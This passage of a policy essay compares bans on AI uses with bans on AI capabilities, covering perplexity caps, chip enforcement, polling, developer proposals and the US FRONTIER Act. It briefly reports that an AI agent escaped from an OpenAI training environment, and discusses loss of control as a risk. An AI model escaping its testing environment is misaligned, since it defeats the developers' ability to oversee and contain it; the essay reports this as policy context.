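A capability ban may be harder to win because more capable AI could bring new medicines, whereas few people miss emotion recognition in offices. OpenAI puts such benefits at the centre of its case for continuing development. Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, credit AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattack in their essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter systems.

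Opponents of a capability cap can cite a recent example of what it might block. In November 2026, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A cap set a year or two earlier might have prevented the proof. But the proof also made other people want a cap. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), the proof and a report on how far AI is speeding up AI research together alarmed many in the industry.

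Advocates of a ban can answer that the world would keep its existing models, which scientists have barely begun to exploit, and that a temporary ban would only delay the benefits of better ones. But if better AI would save a million people a year, a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. People who put that chance at several per cent will think the ban clearly worthwhile, while those who consider extinction science fiction will think it causes five million deaths with no benefit.

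These benefits also have better-organised defenders than the benefits of social scoring did. Patients' groups campaigned for research cloning in the United States in the early 2000s, and they would probably campaign against an AI ban if they thought it would delay a cure.

### Defining the forbidden capability

Drafters of a use ban can name an act that people already recognise. For a capability ban, they have to define in advance what level of capability is too high, and developers spent the last weeks of November 2026 arguing about a possible measure.

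Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers split a text into N pieces called tokens and look at the probability the model gave to each one before seeing it. The average surprise is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a given number.

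Developers compute the score after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. The score doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved a great deal since then, so a cap would restrict developers more today than it would have in 2024.

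In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved on a general index of capabilities, at 52% of the pace of the best open models overall (with a range of 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

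Loss and perplexity are also hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Two models could predict a page equally well, each with a total surprise of 260. If one company's method splits the page into 130 tokens, its model's loss is 2.0 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the other's splits it into 110, the loss is 2.36 and the perplexity about 10.6. A regulator could correct for this by dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens, but would also have to choose the test text and keep it out of every company's training data.

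Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he thought a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A rule meant to slow AI would then shift development into a stage of training that the rule cannot measure.

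A ban could instead define dangerous abilities by testing for them directly. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests an uplift study in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps. So a definition is possible for at least some dangers. But the grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not on track to be accurate enough for rules that depend on them, and the problem has grown as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing what it cannot do. When a model passes every test, the tests are too easy to show this.

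Use bans are vague too, but their vagueness is easier to tolerate. The EU's lawmakers, for example, left courts and regulators to work out when the effects of a social score are disproportionate. A wrong decision about a welfare office harms a limited number of people, and a judge can reverse it. If a regulator wrongly clears a model that can escape its developer's control, no court may be able to undo the harm.

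### Complaints and chips

Under a use ban, someone denied a loan because of an unlawful score can complain to a regulator, who then demands the lender's records. To enforce a capability ban, a government would have to know about a training run beforehand, because nobody outside the company sees it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would need "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. They pointed out that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders rises.

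For now, however, inspectors would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, far fewer than the people who run nudifier apps. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips these developers depend on, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The developers' data centres are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that human-level AI is "not inevitable" and that governments could still prevent it.

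Governments have also begun to police access to chips, although their motive is rivalry. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Officials who can identify who is renting chips in a third country could use much the same skills to enforce a treaty.

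Inspectors would also have to look inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A government could make such access compulsory, but for now it depends on Anthropic's permission.

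This advantage may not last. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency tripled each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. A capability ban would therefore be easiest to enforce in its first years, and harder to enforce for governments that wait for better evidence of danger.

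### Victims who do not exist yet

A ban on superintelligence may be harder to win because its campaigners can only describe people who might die, whereas women whom Grok users had digitally undressed in photographs could tell legislators what had happened to them.

Psychologists have found that people tend to give more to help one identified victim than to help many described only by statistics. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 when they read about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. Later studies found a much smaller effect on average, so it probably explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of ban. Future victims also cannot testify at a legislative hearing.

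Governments have sometimes acted before there were any victims, as Germany did on embryo cloning. AI already has victims of a sort. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs on 30 November there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Such victims will not necessarily help the case for a capability ban. Humans were presumably behind the attack, so a minister could respond with tougher penalties for hackers.

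### What voters want

The public is worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 2025 survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute was more directly about a ban, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, so the wording may have favored one, but the result is in line with the other two polls.

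Public support on this scale may still not be enough. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun sales, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate. Its opponents cared much more about the issue than most of its supporters did. Wilson's scheme implies the same outcome for AI unless voters begin to choose candidates based on their positions on AI, which they mostly did not do in 2026.

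A capability ban needs voters who will punish politicians for blocking it, whereas use bans needed little public support because few people opposed them.

### Developers who ask for limits

Altman and Brockman propose two principles in their November essay. The first would limit how far AI may surpass people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. This position differs greatly from what they wrote in 2023.

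*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plans in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that the company wanted an international body able to slow AI development. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that limits on how smart a model may be were a main topic at a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profits in Berkeley in early October. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development. Kaplan shares this aim and writes that the world must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

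The argument from concentrated costs is weaker here because some of the companies that would lose money under a limit are asking for one, which makers of social scoring systems never did. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The company said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it wanted shared rules because cautious developers could otherwise be left behind.

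OpenAI's essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to one that did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a comment on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is slightly unfair, because the essay does offer a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the criticism is otherwise fair, because the essay leaves out the details needed to turn its principle into a rule. Brockman has also helped to pay for a campaign against strict state laws, so he evidently supports some limits more than others.

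Developers who say they support limits on AI capabilities may need a law even if they are sincere. An agreement between competitors to hold back their best products could break competition law, and any company outside the agreement would gain from it. If the leading developers asked Congress for a binding limit with penalties, that would be much stronger evidence of their sincerity than an essay.

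### Washington and London in November 2026

Trump and Burnham both spoke about the dangers of AI in the second half of November, eleven days apart.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need very careful management. He then rejected regulation, but reports differ on which kind. Hürriyet Daily News quoted him opposing "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on the White House press pool, quoted him opposing "robust regulation". Only the first version would leave room for a strict American law. In both reports, he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

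Trump's record suggests that he prefers promises from companies. On 29 September, he and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

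Burnham began with a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Byrne's transcript, the letter says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he called for guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the principle he wants other governments to accept, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He hopes for an agreement in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

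The two leaders differ more in tone than in policy. Neither has proposed banning a capability, and Burnham's government opposes the British superintelligence bill. Their clearest difference is over whether countries should set limits together. This is roughly what one would expect, because most of the companies that a limit would restrain are American. Britain can ask for a limit while most of the burden falls on others.

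China's position is less clear. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents, but neither offered to slow AI development, and IANS reports that Xi also used the summit to urge wider use of AI and called it an engine of growth.

### What an incident could change

The escape at OpenAI was a mild case of the kind of incident campaigners had warned about. The company paused its own work for a time, and the White House had a voluntary accord before the end of September, but Congress did not pass a law. A disaster with many deaths would put much more pressure on governments, but they might take over the leading developers for military purposes instead of banning what those developers build.

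| Difference | Lasting, or open to change after an incident? |
|---|---|
| A few rich companies would bear the cost | Lasting, though some may accept a limit that binds their rivals too |
| A state that stops alone may fall behind | Could change if rivals come to fear the same disaster, but they would still need inspections |
| A ban gives up medicines and other benefits | Lasting |
| Nobody has agreed how to define the forbidden capability | Partly lasting; an incident could show which ability to forbid, but not how to measure it |
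| Enforcement means monitoring chips and training | Lasting, and likely to get harder as training becomes more efficient |
| There are no identifiable victims | Would change at once |
| Voters are worried but seldom vote on AI | Could change quickly, and could fade again |
| The US government opposes binding limits | Could change after an incident or an election |

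## Can use bans get in the way of capability bans?

Use bans could make capability bans somewhat harder to win if politicians or voters come to treat limits on how AI is used as a substitute for limits on what companies may build. Researchers call it crowding out when a weaker measure lowers support for a stronger one. People who think governments shouldn't limit AI development at all are the most likely to offer use bans as a substitute.

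### "Regulate uses, not models"

IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked US senators in May 2023 to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and some leading AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, take much the same view.

Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer can't know how each motor will be used, and a law that held the manufacturer responsible for the bombs would mostly make blenders more expensive.

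The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more careful version of the argument in 2024. If someone uses a model to write a persuasive email, the same text could be honest marketing or part of a scam, depending on the link the sender adds, which the model has no access to. The developer therefore can't determine whether the email is harmful by testing the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

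Supporters of this doctrine also worry about open-weight models. Developers can't supervise how people use these models, so a rule that holds developers responsible for misuse could end open releases first. Universities and small firms, which could never afford to train a frontier model, depend on those releases.

The doctrine works well when harm requires a user whom the police can find and a court can deter, as is roughly the case with email fraud. It works badly for a model that escapes during testing, because nobody has used it for anything, or for one that thieves steal before its release. And if someone uses a model to start an epidemic, punishing them afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Ng's comparison to a motor fails for the escaped model, because a motor doesn't do anything while it sits in the factory.

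People who think the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models can still support a wide range of use bans, and many do. Use bans are therefore a convenient alternative to offer when legislators propose a limit on models. Newsom did this when he vetoed SB 1047 and pointed to the narrower AI laws he had signed.

### Congress tries to divide the work

The Republican majority in the US House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The measure covered rules on uses as well as rules on models, so supporters of laws on deepfakes, children's safety and musicians' voices fought it together. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

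An attempt to put a similar measure in a defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them.

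On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which treats AI models differently from their uses. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the draft as barring states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the restriction would end after three years, and that Trahan's office expected it to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

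Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have regulated models at the federal level, so they do not hold the doctrine themselves. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, wanted one national standard for how companies develop models, but wanted states and parents to keep the power to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

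Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think that this justified overriding the states. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but called the audits "aggressive". According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

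The sponsors came back seven weeks later with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate the development of AI models | Impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents |
| What states could still do | Regulate deployment and use | Regulate deployment and use, without imposing duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models |
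| When the limit on states ends | After three years | No end date |
| Federal power to stop a model | None; the draft relied on private audits | The commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use |

Under the July bill, a state could perhaps still forbid models with a given ability, because a flat prohibition is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. But the state could not newly require developers to reveal their test results, let an auditor in or obtain approval before training, so it might have no good way to find out whether anyone was breaking the ban. A developer would also argue in court that the bill protects state rules on use only if they leave training and release alone.

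At the federal level, the bill goes further towards a capability ban than any law on AI uses. It would let the commerce secretary stop work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. A provisional order could last 45 days. After that, the secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it repeatedly. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

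The sponsors seem to accept that some dangers arise before a model is used. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing or storing a model, and they count stolen model weights and loss of control as safety incidents. In the July announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

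The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, ARI, still objected to the limits on state law and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, but Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) notes that any AI law would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the new Congress as a chance to pass modest rules.

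These bills show one way use laws could hurt campaigners for capability bans. In 2025 the people defending use laws also protected frontier laws, because the same clause threatened both. If Congress promises to leave use laws alone, many of those people will have less reason to fight, and frontier laws will lose some of their most popular defenders. Use laws did not cause the bills, though, since companies would want to escape state frontier laws even if states had never restricted any uses of AI.

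Congress has found it easier to agree on rules for AI uses than on limits to AI capabilities. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images. By then, the Senate had passed a bill that lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had passed a children's safety package with rules for chatbots. A bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of AI data centres until Congress required federal review of AI products before release had only been introduced. We would expect this pattern if use laws were crowding out stricter ones, but also if use laws were just easier to pass.

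### The carbon tax and the nudge

The best-known experiments on crowding out are about climate policy. A nudge is a measure that steers people towards a choice without forcing them or charging them more. Critics had long suspected that governments adopt nudges to avoid harder measures. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise nudges, complained that the only source anyone cited for this was an opinion piece that George Loewenstein had co-written. In Springer Nature Communities' *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, two of Loewenstein's colleagues, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, recall reading the piece and being puzzled that nobody had tested the idea.

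Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein then ran six studies, which they published in 2019 as *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. In the first, some participants could only decide whether to introduce a carbon tax, and 70.3% were in favour. Others could also choose a nudge towards green energy. They could choose both measures, yet far fewer of them chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. In a second version, the researchers stressed the cost of the tax when describing it to half the participants, to test whether the effect depends on how painful the tax seems. In one of the six studies, the participants were people involved in making policy, and offering the nudge lowered their support for the tax too.

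Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when people learned that the nudge would achieve little, and when they learned that the government could use carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes. People who learned how little the nudge would do did not like it any less, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Hagmann and Loewenstein worked.

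Other researchers have found different results. Seth Werfel's 2017 experiment in Japan supports crowding out, since people who had just listed the ways they saved energy at home became less willing to back a carbon tax. But Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that reminding people of their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Christine Merk and colleagues found that Germans who were told about a possible technical fix for global warming, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, bought more carbon offsets than people who hadn't heard of it, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. The weaker measure can evidently push opinion in either direction, depending on whether people take it as a sign that the problem is under control or that it is serious.

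### Would the same happen with AI?

None of these experiments was about AI, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect from bans on AI uses. Crowding out is more likely between measures against the same danger. A green energy nudge and a carbon tax both reduce emissions, so one can plausibly replace the other, but a ban on social scoring does nothing about biological weapons, and few people would think it did. That may be why the milder law that displaced New York's release ban was California's frontier law, not one on deepfakes.

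Voters also expect to pay a carbon tax themselves, so they have a motive to look for something cheaper. The most visible costs of a capability ban, though, would fall on a few companies, so politicians who depend on those companies for jobs and donations have a stronger motive than voters to look for an alternative. They might welcome a use ban that lets them show concern about AI without giving up much.

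A survey could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would ask one group of people whether they support a ban on releasing AI models that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A second group would first read that making such a weapon is already a serious crime, with or without AI. A third would read the same thing, plus a sentence explaining that the criminal law does not stop a company from releasing the model. If crowding out works as it did with the carbon tax, support should be lower in the second group than in the first or third. A fourth group could read about the EU's ban on social scoring instead. If the precedent argument is right, support should be higher in that group than in the first.

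If 60% of the first group supported the ban, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55% in the second.

Campaigners might not want to wait for the results. Hagmann and colleagues' remedy was to tell people how little the weaker measure does, and this did not reduce support for it. The organisers of the Global Call come closer to doing the opposite when they present existing bans as proof that governments have already made a start. This may suggest to people who are merely worried that someone is already dealing with the problem.

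### What a list of bans leaves out

A short list of prohibitions can also suggest that everything else is allowed. The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* holds that mentioning one thing excludes the others. A developer accused of building something too dangerous could point out that EU lawmakers have twice considered which AI practices to forbid and left this one out.

The AI Act partly guards against this reading. Under Article 5, its prohibitions do not affect those in other EU laws, so a practice can be missing from the list and still be illegal. But the Act limits what national governments can add. According to its preamble, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. If the French parliament banned the sale of AI systems that can copy themselves, a developer could challenge the law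 as a barrier to trade within the EU. France would have more freedom if it could justify the ban on national security grounds.

So the law that campaigners cite as a precedent may stop a willing European government from going first. The EU's reason is much like Houchin's, since a company that sells in many places wants one set of rules. The obstacle is the law's promise of uniform rules rather than its bans on uses, but the two came in the same package, and in practice campaigners can't have the bans without the promise.

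### Bans that nobody enforces

A ban that people openly ignore might put governments off bans altogether. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after years of smuggling and corruption, and nobody has seriously tried to restore it since. If nudifier sites stay online in Europe and American police keep getting around local bans on face recognition by having neighboring counties run the searches, a minister could reasonably ask why a ban on frontier AI capabilities, which are much more valuable, would work any better.

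Frustration with a failing ban can also lead to a stricter one, as Volokh's theory predicts and as happened with nudifiers. This is probably more likely when legislators can see a better place to intervene. They couldn't see one for alcohol, because anyone with sugar and yeast can make it at home. But they could target the suppliers of nudifiers instead of the users, and a minister who concluded that use bans don't work could likewise target the few frontier developers.

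### How to tell which effect is at work

If a use ban passes and a capability ban fails, that does not show that the use ban got in the way, because most capability bans would fail anyway, for the reasons of cost and rivalry already described. It is also weak evidence when opponents cite a use ban as a reason to stop there, because they would have opposed the stricter measure on some other ground.

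The best evidence would come from comparing legislatures that narrowly passed a use ban with legislatures that narrowly rejected one, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. If capability bans later advanced more often where the use ban had passed, the use ban probably helped as a precedent, and if they advanced less often, it probably crowded them out. Nobody can run this comparison yet, because too few legislatures have voted on a capability ban.

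Until then, we can learn more from individual legislators than from totals. If a legislator stopped backing a capability ban after a use ban passed, saying that the problem was solved, that would be a clear case of crowding out. A clear case of precedent would be a legislator who opposed all limits on AI, reluctantly voted for a use ban, saw that it did no damage and then supported a limit on capabilities. Legislators who supported both from the start, as Sanders did with facial recognition and superintelligence, don't help us judge which effect is stronger.
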